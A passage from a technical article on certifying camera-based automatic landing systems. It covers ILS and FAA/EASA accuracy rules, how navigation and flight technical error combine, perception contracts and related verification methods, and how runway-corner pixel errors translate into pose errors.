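| APV-I | 16 m / 20 m | 40 m / 50 m | 10 s |
| APV-II | 16 m / 8 m | 40 m / 20 m | 6 s |
| Category I | 16 m / 6 to 4 m | 40 m / 35 to 10 m | 6 s |

The integrity risk is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach in all three cases.

These figures apply to the part of the approach before the pilot takes over by eye, so they are not suitable as tolerances for an automatic landing. At touchdown, a sideways error of 16 m would use up the whole lateral allowance of the airliner discussed above, and an error just inside the 40 m alert limit would put it off the runway. For landings in poorer visibility, Annex 10 adds technical requirements to those in the table.

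The ILS standards are more useful because they state the lateral error at the runway threshold. The localizer, the radio beam for lateral guidance, defines a course line that should coincide with the runway centreline. In Category I, the average course line must stay within 10.5 m of the centreline. In Category II, where the pilot may descend to 30 m before seeing the runway, the limit is 7.5 m. In Category III, which allows lower descents and includes fully automatic landings, it is 3 m. Bends in the Category III beam may add about 3.4 m near the threshold (95% probability).

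If a Category III localizer's course line shifts by more than 6 m, a ground monitor must raise a warning and remove the signal within two seconds. The 6 m threshold works much like an alert limit. At the highest service level, the probability that the localizer radiates false guidance during a landing may be at most 0.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the probability that it loses its signal in any 30-second period may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁶.

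The glide path has an angular limit. For Category III its angle must stay within 4% of the nominal value, which is 0.12° for a 3° path. This amounts to an error of about 2.4 m when the aircraft is 60 m above the runway, and shrinks as the aircraft descends. (The ILS and satellite figures date from 2020, and later amendments may have changed some of them.)

These requirements are much stricter about wrong signals than missing ones, and so are the FAA's rules for the equipment on board. In flight tests, at least 95% of approaches that get below 500 ft should end in a successful landing, so up to 5% may end in a go-around because of failures or poor performance. For a system that simply disengages when it fails, failures should force a go-around below 100 ft in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches. But an undetected malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a go-around must be "extremely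 improbable", which the FAA defines as a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less. Such figures could help decide how often a landing network may output f(x) = none.

### Navigation error and flight technical error

An aircraft can be in the wrong place because its position estimate is wrong or because it hasn't followed the intended path closely enough. Let p be its true position, p̂ the estimated position and p* the intended position. Then

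p − p* = (p − p̂) + (p̂ − p*).

The left side is the total system error. The first term on the right is the navigation error, which for a camera-based system is the error in the estimated pose. The second is the flight technical error, the difference between the aircraft's estimated position and its intended position. Gusts, slow control responses and imprecise flying contribute to it. The FAA's definition of this error excludes blunders such as selecting the wrong procedure.

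The onboard system can measure the flight technical error, because it has both p̂ and p*, but it can't measure the navigation error from the same data. Suppose the camera-based estimate is 5 m to the left of the aircraft's true position. The autopilot then steers until the estimate is on the centreline, and the aircraft flies 5 m to the right of the centreline while the deviation display reads zero. An alarm for excessive deviation, which the FAA accepts but doesn't require, would not sound.

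The FAA's tracking requirement also covers only the flight technical error. From 300 ft down to touchdown, the aircraft should stay within 25 microamps of the indicated course 95% of the time. Microamps measure the current that moves the needle of an ILS display. Full deflection is 150 microamps, or about 105 m at the threshold, so 25 microamps is about 18 m. An error of 18 m is larger than the example airliner is allowed at touchdown even once in a million landings, so the touchdown limits require much closer tracking.

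The division into two errors assumes that p* is correct. For satellite-guided landings, the FAA classifies corrupted path data as a hazardous condition, and undetected changes to the data must be extremely remote (a probability of at most 10⁻⁷). A camera-based system depends similarly on its runway database, so errors like the wrong runway width in Florida need a separate allowance or check.

### How much is left for navigation?

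Suppose that a landing tolerates a total lateral error of 10 m and that flight technical error takes up 6 m. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any rule. The error left for navigation depends on what the two figures represent.

If they are 95% limits on independent, normally distributed errors with zero mean, the variances add, and so do the squares of the limits:

N² + 6² = 10², so N = 8 m.

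The navigation allowance is larger than the 4 m difference because independent errors often partly cancel and are rarely both large in the same direction.

If the numbers are hard limits, the designer has to allow for both errors reaching their limits on the same side:

N + 6 = 10, so N = 4 m.

A robustness specification limits the error to N on every image in X but contains no probabilities, so the designer can't use it to work out how often the error comes close to N or in which direction it points. A network that passes with N = 8 m may be within 1 m on nearly every image in X, or 8 m off to the right on all of them. In the second case, a flight technical error of 6 m to the right puts the aircraft 14 m off. Only the worst-case sum of the two errors covers every network that passes, and using it halves the tolerance that the rest of the derivation starts from.

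Physical conditions are another reason for caution about the random sum. It works best when errors change from moment to moment, because filtering then removes much of them. An error caused by low sun, an unusual threshold marking or a wet runway may last for the whole approach, and filtering six images a second doesn't help if they all produce the same error.

The 4 m limit may be too strict, because gusts are random and 6 m is usually a 95% figure rather than a hard limit. A mixed calculation accounts for this by treating the navigation error as a constant offset of unknown direction and the flight technical error as random, with a standard deviation of 6/1.96 ≈ 3.1 m. With an offset of 8 m, any deviation of more than 2 m to the same side breaks the 10 m limit, which happens about 26% of the time. With an offset of 4 m, it happens 2.5% of the time. To keep the total within 10 m for 95%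 of the time, the offset can be at most 5 m. This is only 1 m more than the worst-case sum allows, and well below the 8 m allowed by the random sum.

The FAA similarly combines worst-case and probabilistic requirements for faults in satellite guidance. For any navigation error that an undetected fault can cause, the landing must stay within the touchdown limits, and the probability of violating most of these limits must be at most 10⁻⁵. The applicant cannot take into account how unlikely the fault is, but can include the probability that a monitor detects it. The applicant may treat the error as a constant bias throughout the approach and landing, which the FAA calls the worst case. Wind, weight and other conditions still vary according to their distributions.

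This rule is the closest in form to a robustness specification of the landing rules described here, because it covers every navigation error up to a certain size and uses probability only for the rest of the landing. For a camera, a proof about the network could in principle bound the navigation error, and a simulation could then check the touchdown limits for every error within that bound. The allowable bound depends on how the particular aircraft responds to a wrong estimate, so setting it requires an analysis of guidance and control.

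### Do these rules apply to a camera?

Regulators wrote these rules around radio and later satellite guidance. FAA (1968) guidance on automatic landing already assumed ILS signals of a stated accuracy. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) explicitly limits the automatic-landing section to aeroplanes that land with ILS, its microwave equivalent or satellite guidance corrected by a ground station. This excludes systems that rely on a camera alone. The European standards body EUROCAE has a separate standard for uncrewed aircraft, *Minimum Aviation Systems Performance Standard for RPAS Automatic Take-off and Landing* (2021), which covers fixed-wing aircraft that land under instrument flight rules without visual assistance from the remote pilot.

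The criteria in the FAA's 2026 circular are also tailored to ILS and ground-corrected satellite guidance, but the circular is more open to alternatives. Applicants may establish the intended flight path by other means if they show that those means are feasible. One example in the circular is a vision enhancement system that senses the runway surface, lights or markings. The circular doesn't specify whether this example covers a neural network that computes the pose.

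The touchdown limits should carry over to camera-based landing with little difficulty. The FAA describes its basic criteria as independent of the type of landing system, and the position of the runway edge does not depend on the aircraft's sensor. EASA's general principle that automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing also applies easily to camera-based systems. EASA also forbids applicants to scale down failure probabilities on the grounds that only some landings are automatic.

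The allowances for guidance errors are much harder to transfer to a camera. The FAA's circular includes a model of satellite navigation error for applicants to use in the landing simulation. The model generates smoothed random noise in three directions and can add faults. The circular has no such model for a camera, whose errors depend on distance, light, the runway's appearance and the images used in training. Applicants who replace the satellite model with their own must document the new model's basis and validity, and applicants using a camera would presumably have to do at least as much.

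It is also unclear how to monitor a camera's pose estimate. An ILS has ground equipment that measures the beam and switches it off within seconds if the error is too large. Nothing outside the aircraft checks the camera's estimate, so the aircraft would have to detect a bad one itself. The 6 m monitor limit and the two-second delay were not chosen for that task.

The circular's landing criteria are for low-visibility Category II and III conditions, in which an ordinary camera may not see the runway until very late, if at all. Applying the Category III touchdown limits to a daylight system like Daedalean's is a sensible engineering choice, but the circular doesn't require it.

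How much a robustness proof would count towards approval is also unsettled. EASA and the FAA ask for simulation backed by flight tests, and a proof that covers small changes to selected images would not replace either. It could support the claim that the navigation error stays within the simulated range, if the applicant also shows that the images in service belong to the sets the proof covers.

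## How much pose error can guidance and control absorb?

How much error an autopilot can absorb depends mainly on how long the error lasts. A one-line model of lateral control shows why. Let x(k) be the aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline when the camera takes image k, and let e(k) be the error of the estimate, so that the autopilot receives x(k) + e(k). Before the next image, it removes a fraction K of this apparent deviation:

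x(k+1) = x(k) − K·(x(k) + e(k)).

K lies between 0 and 1, and the model leaves out wind and inertia.

### Lasting errors and brief ones

Suppose the estimate is always off by the same amount ε. Adding ε to both sides gives

x(k+1) + ε = (1 − K)·(x(k) + ε),

so x(k) approaches −ε. The whole error ends up as a real deviation, and a smaller K only delays this. With K = 0.1 and six images a second, as in the Daedalean prototype, 90% of the error has become deviation after 22 images, or less than four seconds. Many autopilots have an integral term, which adds up past deviations to remove steady offsets. It doesn't help here, because it drives the estimated deviation to zero and not the true one.

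If the errors are instead independent from image to image, with zero mean and standard deviation σ, they largely cancel. The variance V of the deviation settles where V = (1 − K)²·V + K²σ², which gives a standard deviation of

√(K/(2 − K))·σ.

At K = 0.1 this is about 0.23σ, so 1 m of noise in each estimate makes the aircraft wander by about 23 cm.

Real errors usually lie somewhere between these cases. If errors in consecutive images have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by the same factor with each further image, the deviation is 0.71σ. At a correlation of 0.99, the errors cancel almost not at all and the deviation is 0.96σ. An error of ε in a single image moves the aircraft by only 0.1ε, while the same error in ten consecutive images moves it by 0.65ε.

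A pose tolerance therefore has to state whether errors may persist across images, because a 4 m limit on persistent errors is a very different requirement from a 4 m limit on independent ones. A robustness proof treats each image separately, so it can't show that errors are independent, and the designer has to assume that they persist. This assumption also has an empirical basis, since perception errors, unlike the sensor noise in control textbooks, can be heavily biased and depend on the vehicle's state (*Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, 2022).

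In the one-line model, no sequence of errors within ±ε does more harm than a constant one. This agrees with the FAA's view that a constant bias is the worst case, but it isn't true of every autopilot. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, analyse a simulated landing in which the autopilot steers by setting the yaw rate. For small angles and the simulated speed of 10 m/s, their equations reduce to

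ÿ = −1.1·ẏ − (y + e),

where y is the lateral deviation and the dots mark rates of change. After a step in e, this loop overshoots its final value by about 13%. An error that switches sign in time with the oscillation can push the aircraft to 1.29ε. If landing rules and gusts leave 4 m for the effects of perception error, the lateral tolerance has to be about 3.1 m.

The same autopilot is much more sensitive to pitch error than to yaw error. A constant yaw error of 1° shifts the aircraft sideways by 0.19 m. A constant pitch error of 1° can build up to a height error of 17 m if it lasts long enough, because the autopilot responds as strongly to 1° of pitch as to 17 m of height. On a straight 3° path, being 12 m too low is enough to move the touchdown point to the near limit. Taking pitch from the aircraft's inertial sensors would remove this dependence on the camera. In general, each of the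 six pose values needs a tolerance derived from the loop that uses it.

For more complicated autopilots, a computer can search for the worst sequence of errors. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimation error as an opponent who always chooses the most harmful value within a given bound. They compute V(x, t), the smallest safety margin that this opponent can force from state x between time t and the end of the run. States with a positive V are safe against every error sequence within the bound. When the method can solve for the opponent's choice exactly, it also gives the worst error sequence. For a neural controller, it uses bounds on the controller's output, which keeps the proof sound but may reject safe states. One test case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, guided by a wing-mounted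 camera.

Simulation can handle models that are too detailed for such a proof. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) simulated a Beechcraft Baron flying the last 800 m of an approach to Ann Arbor. They wrote the landing requirements in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, checked them against records of two real flights, and then used a search program to look for violations. According to Li and colleagues, the study computes how much perception error the landing tolerates and then finds states in which the vision system's error exceeds that tolerance. Like other testing, such a search can't prove that a tolerance is small enough. Shoouri's team also found the camera's altitude estimates less reliable and added the barometer's reading.

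### Perception contracts

A single error limit has to cover the worst position and the worst light, and may then be too loose to prove anything. A perception contract is a limit that varies with the true state. In the definition that Li and colleagues use, o(x, λ) is the estimate that the perception system gives when the aircraft is in state x and the light or weather is λ. The contract M assigns a set M(x) of estimates to each state x. It has to meet two conditions for a chosen set of states D, conditions Λ, starting states X₀ and safe states S:

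- Conformance: for all x in D and λ in Λ, o(x, λ) is in M(x).
- Correctness: if the autopilot receives any estimate from M(x) at each step, every run from X₀ stays in S.

Conformance is a robustness specification whose tolerance depends on the state and whose input set contains every image the camera could take in D under Λ. Correctness depends only on the aircraft, the autopilot and the sets M(x), not on any images. Correctness allows the estimate to be wrong in the same direction at every step, so it covers persistent errors.

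Suppose that in the one-line model the estimate is within 1 m on the centreline and the possible error grows by 0.2 m for each metre of deviation. The contract is then

M(x) = [x − 1 − 0.2·|x|, x + 1 + 0.2·|x|].

With K = 0.1, the next deviation is at most 0.9·|x| + 0.1·(1 + 0.2·|x|) = 0.92·|x| + 0.1. An aircraft that starts within 1.25 m of the centreline therefore stays within 1.25 m. A fixed tolerance valid out to 10 m from the centreline would have to be 3 m, and would guarantee only that the deviation stays within 3 m.

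### Learning a contract from samples

Nobody can derive M for a real vision system from first principles, so Li and colleagues learn it from examples. Each M(x) is a ball with a centre M_c(x) and a radius M_r(x). Their program samples states and lighting conditions, runs the vision system on the resulting images, and fits M_c by ordinary regression to predict the average estimate for each true state. If the system tends to place the aircraft too high at long range, the centre shifts upward there, and the radius only has to cover the scatter around this bias.

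The radius comes from quantile regression, which fits a curve so that a chosen share of the data lies below it. For a share of 91%, the penalty is 0.91 for each unit by which a point lies above the curve and 0.09 for each unit by which a point lies below it. The curve that minimizes the total penalty leaves about 9% of the points above it. The resulting contract is looser where the estimates scatter more widely.

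The true conformance p is the probability that a new estimate falls inside the contract. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share p̂ in a sample of n can exceed it: with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A gap of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires ln(100)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 23,000 samples. Halving the gap requires four times as many. The landing study used 99.9% confidence, which requires about 34,500 samples for a gap of 0.01, and the team rounded this up to 40,000.

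However, the inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling. The learning program fits the contract to the same samples from which it computes p̂, so p̂ is probably somewhat too high. Computing p̂ on a separate test set would remove this problem. The samples also have to come from the distribution that the aircraft encounters in service, and Li and colleagues list distribution shift as a limitation of their method.

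### Narrowing the conditions until the proof works

A contract that covers all lighting conditions may be too loose to prove correctness. Li and colleagues therefore start with the full range of conditions and narrow it only as needed. Their algorithm, DaRePC, learns a contract and computes the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in at each moment under that contract, from a given set of starting states. If the reachable set stays inside S, the starting states pass. If it lies entirely outside S at some moment, the algorithm returns the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

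Often the reachable set is partly inside and partly outside. The algorithm then splits the starting set in two, removes conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and learns a new contract for the rest. It always keeps one nominal condition in which a safe landing is known to be possible. This process provably ends if the contracts shrink towards the system's actual output as the conditions narrow, and the system meets or breaks the requirement by some margin.

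The algorithm doesn't recheck starting states that passed under an earlier contract. This is safe only if each new contract lies inside the old one. Li and colleagues tested this with 80,000 samples and found that the contracts after three and six reductions were nested.

### The auto-landing study

The simulated aircraft starts 2,300 m from touchdown at a height of 120 m and follows a 3° path. The vision system uses a neural network to find keypoints on the runway and PnP to compute the pose. The analysis runs the real code of this pipeline. To meet the safety requirement, the aircraft must stay inside a series of rectangular regions that shrink towards the runway, and it has to abandon the approach if it leaves them.

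The lighting conditions are defined by the ambient intensity, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 with a nominal value of 1.0, and the sun's angle to the runway, which ranges from about −6° to 34°. For the first starting set, which is 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, the algorithm found a safe set of lighting conditions after 12 refinements, with a contract that held for 92.4% of the samples, above the 90% target.

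The safe set has an irregular shape, so a requirement with separate limits for light intensity and sun angle would not describe it accurately. The algorithm removed much of the range below an intensity of 0.6 and above 1.15. It also removed a patch near the nominal intensity, between 0.95 and 1.1, with the sun at about 14° to 23°, because glare made the runway too bright for the keypoint detector. At the same sun angles, the system worked at intensities of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the weak ambient light.

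The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 simulated landings under conditions from the safe set, but violated it in 8 of 10 landings under the removed conditions.

The second starting set is 30 m long and 40 m high. The algorithm split it five times and reduced the lighting conditions eight times before returning a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from the returned states failed. The reduced conditions still include the nominal light, in which the first starting set is safe, so the starting height is a more likely cause of the failures than the light.

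The model is much simpler than a real landing. Its aircraft flies at 10 m/s, about a third of a light aircraft's landing speed, the equations contain no wind, and the autopilot can set yaw and pitch rates directly. The requirement covers the path to the runway but not the probabilities in the touchdown rules, and 30 simulated landings are far too few to check those probabilities.

### Is the argument circular?

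Li and colleagues' main proposition requires conformance on a set D that contains every state the real system can reach, but the proof is supposed to establish which states those are. They answer that D can be a crude overestimate, from which the contract then proves a much tighter result.

The proof also works without that requirement. Suppose the contract conforms on D and the reachable set computed from the contract lies inside D. The real aircraft starts in this reachable set. While it is there, it is in D, so its next estimate falls inside the contract. The reachable set therefore already includes the next state, and the same reasoning applies again. If the samples cover all of S, correctness guarantees that the reachable set is inside D, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance where the real system goes.

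More importantly, this step-by-step argument requires conformance at every image, but the learned contract guarantees it for only about nine in ten. In a test with 30 simulated landings, 410 of roughly 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, about 14 per landing, so the proof's premise fails on a typical approach. Yet only one of the 30 simulated landings used to test safety left the computed reachable set. The one-line model suggests that this is because isolated errors have little effect. But the contract does not limit how far outside M(x) an estimate may fall or how many consecutive estimates may do so.

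### Starting from the requirement

Instead of measuring the network and checking whether its errors are acceptable, a designer can compute everything the requirement allows. Suppose the aircraft in the one-line model has to stay within 2 m of the centreline, with K = 0.1. An estimate y moves it from x to x − 0.1y, so y is acceptable exactly when

10·(x − 2) ≤ y ≤ 10·(x + 2).

When the aircraft is on the centreline, the estimate from a single image may be wrong by up to 20 m in either direction. When it is 2 m to the right, any estimate from 0 to 40 m is acceptable, so the estimate may be 38 m too large but only 2 m too small. The largest fixed tolerance that stays within these limits at every position is 2 m, the same as the tolerance for a constant error.

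Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute such limits automatically, without analyzing the network. They model the vehicle and its controller as a finite set of states with transitions between them, and first check that the system is safe with perfect estimates. Then they let the estimates take any value and mark the failure states. A program works backwards from these to mark every state from which the system can fail before another estimate arrives, then forbids every estimate that leads to a marked state. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption, which means that, within the model, the system is safe if and only if the perception system produces only these sequences.

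They applied this to TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's distance and heading relative to the centreline of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and turn no more than 35° away from it. The coarsest model divides distance and heading into three ranges each, and the assumption needs 7 states, compared with 99 for the aircraft and controller. With 303 possible outputs, the assumption needs 301 states, and the computation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

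The resulting limits allow larger pose errors in some directions than in others. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 m and 8 m to the right and has turned more than about 12° further right. Only a left turn is safe, so every estimate that makes the controller turn left is acceptable. The estimated position may be wrong by more than 10 m if the estimated heading is correct. But an estimate with the correct position and a heading to the left is forbidden, because the controller would then go straight on. For a network that outputs the pose, these limits define the acceptable set Y more precisely than six separate intervals would.

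The weakest assumption ensures only what the requirement covers. The one-line example allows an error of 20 m on the centreline because its requirement covers only position. The resulting swerve would be large enough for passengers to notice. For a landing, the requirement would also have to cover bank angle, sink rate and heading at touchdown. The coarse model is another weakness, because the guarantee applies only to the model's few positions and headings, not to a real aircraft.

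Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the perception system meets the assumption. They suggest using the assumption for training and testing, or to monitor the network's outputs in operation. The monitor doesn't have access to the true state, so it needs a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. They calculated how often the monitor would raise an alarm, using error rates from 11,108 images. The probability of at least one alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. For a landing system, frequent alarms would mean frequent go-arounds.

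### Designing the autopilot for the errors

Contracts and weakest assumptions take the autopilot as given. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, instead design the controller so that the vehicle stays where its perception works. They assume a known linear model of the vehicle and a learned perception system whose error is at most e₀ at the training points. Within a radius r of these points, the error may grow by at most L for each unit of distance. So at distance D from the nearest training point,

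error ≤ e₀ + L·D.

The distance in turn depends on the error. Let d be the distance from the training data that the vehicle would reach with perfect measurements, and let g be the gain of the loop, the largest deviation that a unit of error can cause. Then D is at most d + g·(largest error). Putting the two together gives

D ≤ (d + g·e₀)/(1 − g·L),

provided that g·L is less than 1 and the result doesn't exceed r. In the one-line model g is 1. With e₀ = 1 m, L = 0.2 and d = 0, the limit is 1.25 m, the same as in the contract example.

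If g·L reaches 1, the errors can cancel the steering. A network that always places the aircraft on the centreline has an error of −x, so L is 1. The autopilot then never corrects the aircraft's position, even though the error is zero on the centreline. Dean and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems the condition can't be relaxed, because some error function with that slope makes the loop unstable.

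The condition becomes a constraint on the controller's design. A loop that reacts less to measurement errors also follows the intended path less closely, so the designer has to compromise. In a driving simulator, robust controllers designed this way kept the vehicle close to the training data, while standard controllers, which ignore how the error grows, let it drift away until perception failed.

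The weak point is L, which Dean and colleagues estimate from dense samples around each training point, with an added margin that relies on the error changing smoothly. A detector that suddenly mistakes a taxiway edge for a runway corner would break this assumption. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) instead uses a uniform error limit, but this holds only while the vehicle stays within a bounded region, so the controller must also keep it there.

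| Approach | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Estimates with their true states and conditions, a model of the aircraft and autopilot, the requirement | A contract and the conditions in which it gives a safe landing, or a counterexample |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | A finite model of the vehicle and controller, the requirement; nothing about the network | All sequences of estimates that keep the modelled system safe |
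| Dean and colleagues | A linear model of the vehicle, the error at the training points, a limit on the error's growth | A controller and a limit on how far the vehicle strays from the training data |

For a new landing system, it makes sense to compute the weakest assumption first, so that the network's developers have a target before they build it. A learned contract can then show whether the finished network's errors fit within that target.

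### From single images to whole approaches

A statistical contract for single images guarantees little about a whole approach. At six images a second, a one-minute approach contains 360 images. If nothing is assumed about how their errors are related, each image must have a 99.997% probability of being within the limits to guarantee a 99% probability that all of them are. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid this per-image requirement by calibrating on entire runs. Each run counts as one example, so errors within it may depend on each other in any way.

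They also divide the state space into regions, each with its own error limits, and use these limits to compute the reachable set. In tests with a simulated car that uses camera images and a small racing car that uses laser scans, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with limits that depend only on time. For a landing, the regions could be ranges of distance to the runway.

Most recent closed-loop work still concerns cars and taxiing aircraft. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives an upper bound on the steady-state error and tests its controllers on a car that follows another. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses TaxiNet again, but replaces the set M(x) with a probability for each possible output, because a contract can't quantify how safe the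 system is when the network breaks it. It extends the approach of *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) to runs during which conditions such as the light change. A contract that holds for about nine images in ten needs such probabilities to account for the rest.

Bougacha and colleagues list several recent landing systems that connect vision to guidance and control, but these connections are tested in simulation and flight rather than proved. The formal work from 2026 concentrates on the pose estimate. *Perception with Guarantees* computes a set of poses that could have produced a given image, and for 100 random poses from a simulated landing, the set always contained the true pose. It relies on camera geometry rather than sampled errors, as do the older NNLander-VeriF framework and *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative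 Models*.

An autopilot would also need a set of possible poses to use a contract in flight, because a contract gives the possible estimates for a known state, and the autopilot knows only the estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned the reverse relation, from estimates to possible states, for a quadcopter. The quadcopter then landed safely on a pad, a task at which a controller without it had failed. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, had a simulated car act on the riskiest state consistent with the current estimate. This prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios and lengthened the corrected runs by only 2.8% on average. The team attributes the other 12 failures to states outside the learned sets, the same lack of full conformance that weakens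 the auto-landing proof.

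## How does a pose tolerance become a tolerance on each runway corner?

Guidance and control analysis sets limits on the pose, such as 4 m sideways. To set a tolerance for the network, the designer has to find which corner errors keep the pose within those limits. This tolerance depends strongly on the distance to the runway and on whether the aircraft's attitude (roll, pitch and yaw) is already known.

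### What one pixel is worth

Take a camera with a focal length f of 2,000 pixels and a runway W = 45 m wide. The camera points along the runway, and inertial sensors supply the attitude exactly, so only the position is unknown. At distance Z, the threshold appears

w = f·W/Z

pixels wide, which is 30 pixels at 3,000 m. The system inverts this formula to get the range, so a small width error δw changes the range by

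δZ ≈ −(Z/w)·δw = −(Z²/(f·W))·δw.

At 3,000 m, one pixel of width error shifts the estimated range by about 100 m. If both corners instead move one pixel in the same direction, the width stays the same and the estimated position moves sideways by Z/f, or 1.5 m.

| Distance | Threshold width | Range error per pixel of width error | Sideways error per pixel of common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 15 px | 400 m | 3 m |
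| 3,000 m | 30 px | 100 m | 1.5 m |
| 1,500 m | 60 px | 25 m | 0.75 m |
| 500 m | 180 px | 2.8 m | 0.25 m |

For a given pixel error, the sideways error grows in proportion to the distance, while the range error grows with the square of the distance. With a sideways tolerance of 4 m, the corners can all shift together by 2.7 pixels at 3,000 m and by 16 pixels at 500 m.

A range error moves the position estimate along the line of sight but leaves the direction to the runway correct. On a 3° path, an estimate that is 100 m too far out is also about 5 m too high. The wrong runway width in Florida had the same effect. A large range error is therefore tolerable for guidance that uses only angles, but not for a flare that starts at a given height.

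Experiments on runway images show errors of the size that the formula predicts. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran PnP on 1,000 images from LARD 2.0. The median position error was 201 m with corners predicted by a network. With the dataset's own corner labels it was still about 70 m, or 2.2% of the distance, which implies a typical distance of roughly 3,200 m. At that distance, a 45 m runway is 12.5 pixels wide in the LARD camera, which has a focal length of 887 pixels, and a one-pixel error in width changes the estimated distance by about 260 m. A width error of less than a third of a pixel is therefore enough to produce a 70 m error. Rounding the labels to whole pixels could cause that much, although the paper doesn't identify the cause. A corner tolerance of one pixel would be far too loose for estimating range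 at this resolution.

### When the attitude is unknown

If PnP also has to estimate the attitude, it needs the far corners as well as the near ones, because a one-pixel shift of both near corners in the same direction could come from a sideways displacement of 1.5 m or a yaw of 0.03°. If the runway is 3,000 m long and starts 3,000 m away, a sideways displacement moves the near corners twice as far in the image as the far ones, while a yaw moves all four by the same amount. PnP can then calculate the displacement from the difference between the near and far shifts, but one pixel of difference corresponds to 3 m of displacement.

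Roll causes larger errors. If the camera rolls by a small angle φ and also moves sideways by its height times φ, the runway's centreline hardly changes in the image apart from a shift that a small yaw can cancel. The roll is then visible only as a slight tilt of the runway's two ends, which are both narrow. If the camera is 150 m above the runway and the network places one near corner a pixel too high relative to the other, PnP's roll estimate is off by about 1.5° and its sideways position estimate by 4 m.

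The range still comes from the widths of the two ends, so a one-pixel error in the near width causes a range error of about 94 m, slightly less than before. The accompanying height error rises from 5 m to 7 m because PnP can no longer use a known pitch angle. Because of this sensitivity, Balduzzi and colleagues did not rely on the four corners alone.

If every coordinate of the four corners can be wrong by up to τ pixels, the worst combination of errors in this example can produce a sideways error of about 18τ m and a range error of about 235τ m. A sideways tolerance of 4.5 m therefore allows an error of only a quarter of a pixel in each coordinate, compared with 3 pixels if the attitude is known.

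*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simulation with a sharper camera and a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. Protection levels are error bounds that hold with a stated probability even if one corner is badly wrong and a consistency check has missed it, so they are larger than pixel noise alone would produce. With one pixel of noise in every coordinate, the along-track bound at 2 km was over 700 m with unknown attitude and below 140 m with known attitude. The bounds for sideways position and height fell from between 24 and 52 m to about 2.5 m and 6 m. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of determining roll and yaw from four corners.

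Inertial sensors can supply the attitude, but the comparison leaves out their error. At 3,000 m, a yaw error of 0.1° shifts the estimated position sideways by 5.2 m, which exceeds the 4.5 m tolerance. At 500 m, the shift is 0.9 m. A designer who uses inertial attitude to relax the corner tolerance must therefore first subtract the inertial error from the pose tolerance.

### A linear map from corner errors to pose errors

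Hand calculations like these work for a simple view of a runway. Luo and colleagues use sensitivity analysis, which gives the same kind of conversion for any set of keypoints and any pose.

Let ξ stand for the six pose numbers and v for the list of all keypoint coordinates. PnP chooses the ξ that minimises the reprojection error G(ξ, v). At the minimum, the slope of G with respect to the pose is zero:

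G_ξ(ξ, v) = 0.

If the keypoints move by a small δv, the slope is no longer zero at the old pose, and the minimum moves by some δξ. To first order, the slope at the new minimum is zero if

G_ξξ·δξ + G_ξv·δv = 0.

Here G_ξξ is the 6 × 6 matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pose. G_ξv contains the mixed derivatives, which describe how the slope changes when a keypoint moves. If G_ξξ can be inverted, the pose error is

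δξ = −G_ξξ⁻¹·G_ξv·δv = M·δv.

The matrix M has six rows, and two columns for each keypoint. Each entry is the change in one pose component per pixel of error in one keypoint coordinate, such as metres of range per pixel of horizontal error in the left near corner. M is 6 × 8 for four runway corners and 6 × 46 for the 23 keypoints on the parked airliner in the study. When PnP minimises the squared pixel distances and the keypoints are exact, M equals (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, where J holds the rates at which the projected keypoints move as the pose changes. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues linearise the projection and get the same matrix, except that they weight each keypoint by its uncertainty.

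The pose tolerance limits each component of δξ to ±εᵢ. Replacing δξ with M·δv gives

−ε ≤ M·δv ≤ ε,

which is twelve linear inequalities on the keypoint errors. They define the polytope P·δv ≤ b, the joint form of a corner specification. M depends only on the camera, the keypoints and the true pose, so a program can compute the polytope for a labelled image without running the network.

The four corners have eight coordinates but the pose has only six numbers, so the corners can move in two independent ways without changing the estimated pose, to first order. In the runway example, one such movement tilts the threshold by one pixel and the far end by two pixels the other way. No roll angle reproduces this movement, so PnP leaves it as a misfit between the measured and reprojected corners. The polytope is unbounded in these directions, so a corner could be hundreds of pixels off and still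 comply. The first-order calculation doesn't hold for errors that large, so a specification based on the polytope should also cap the size of each corner error.

### An independent interval for each keypoint

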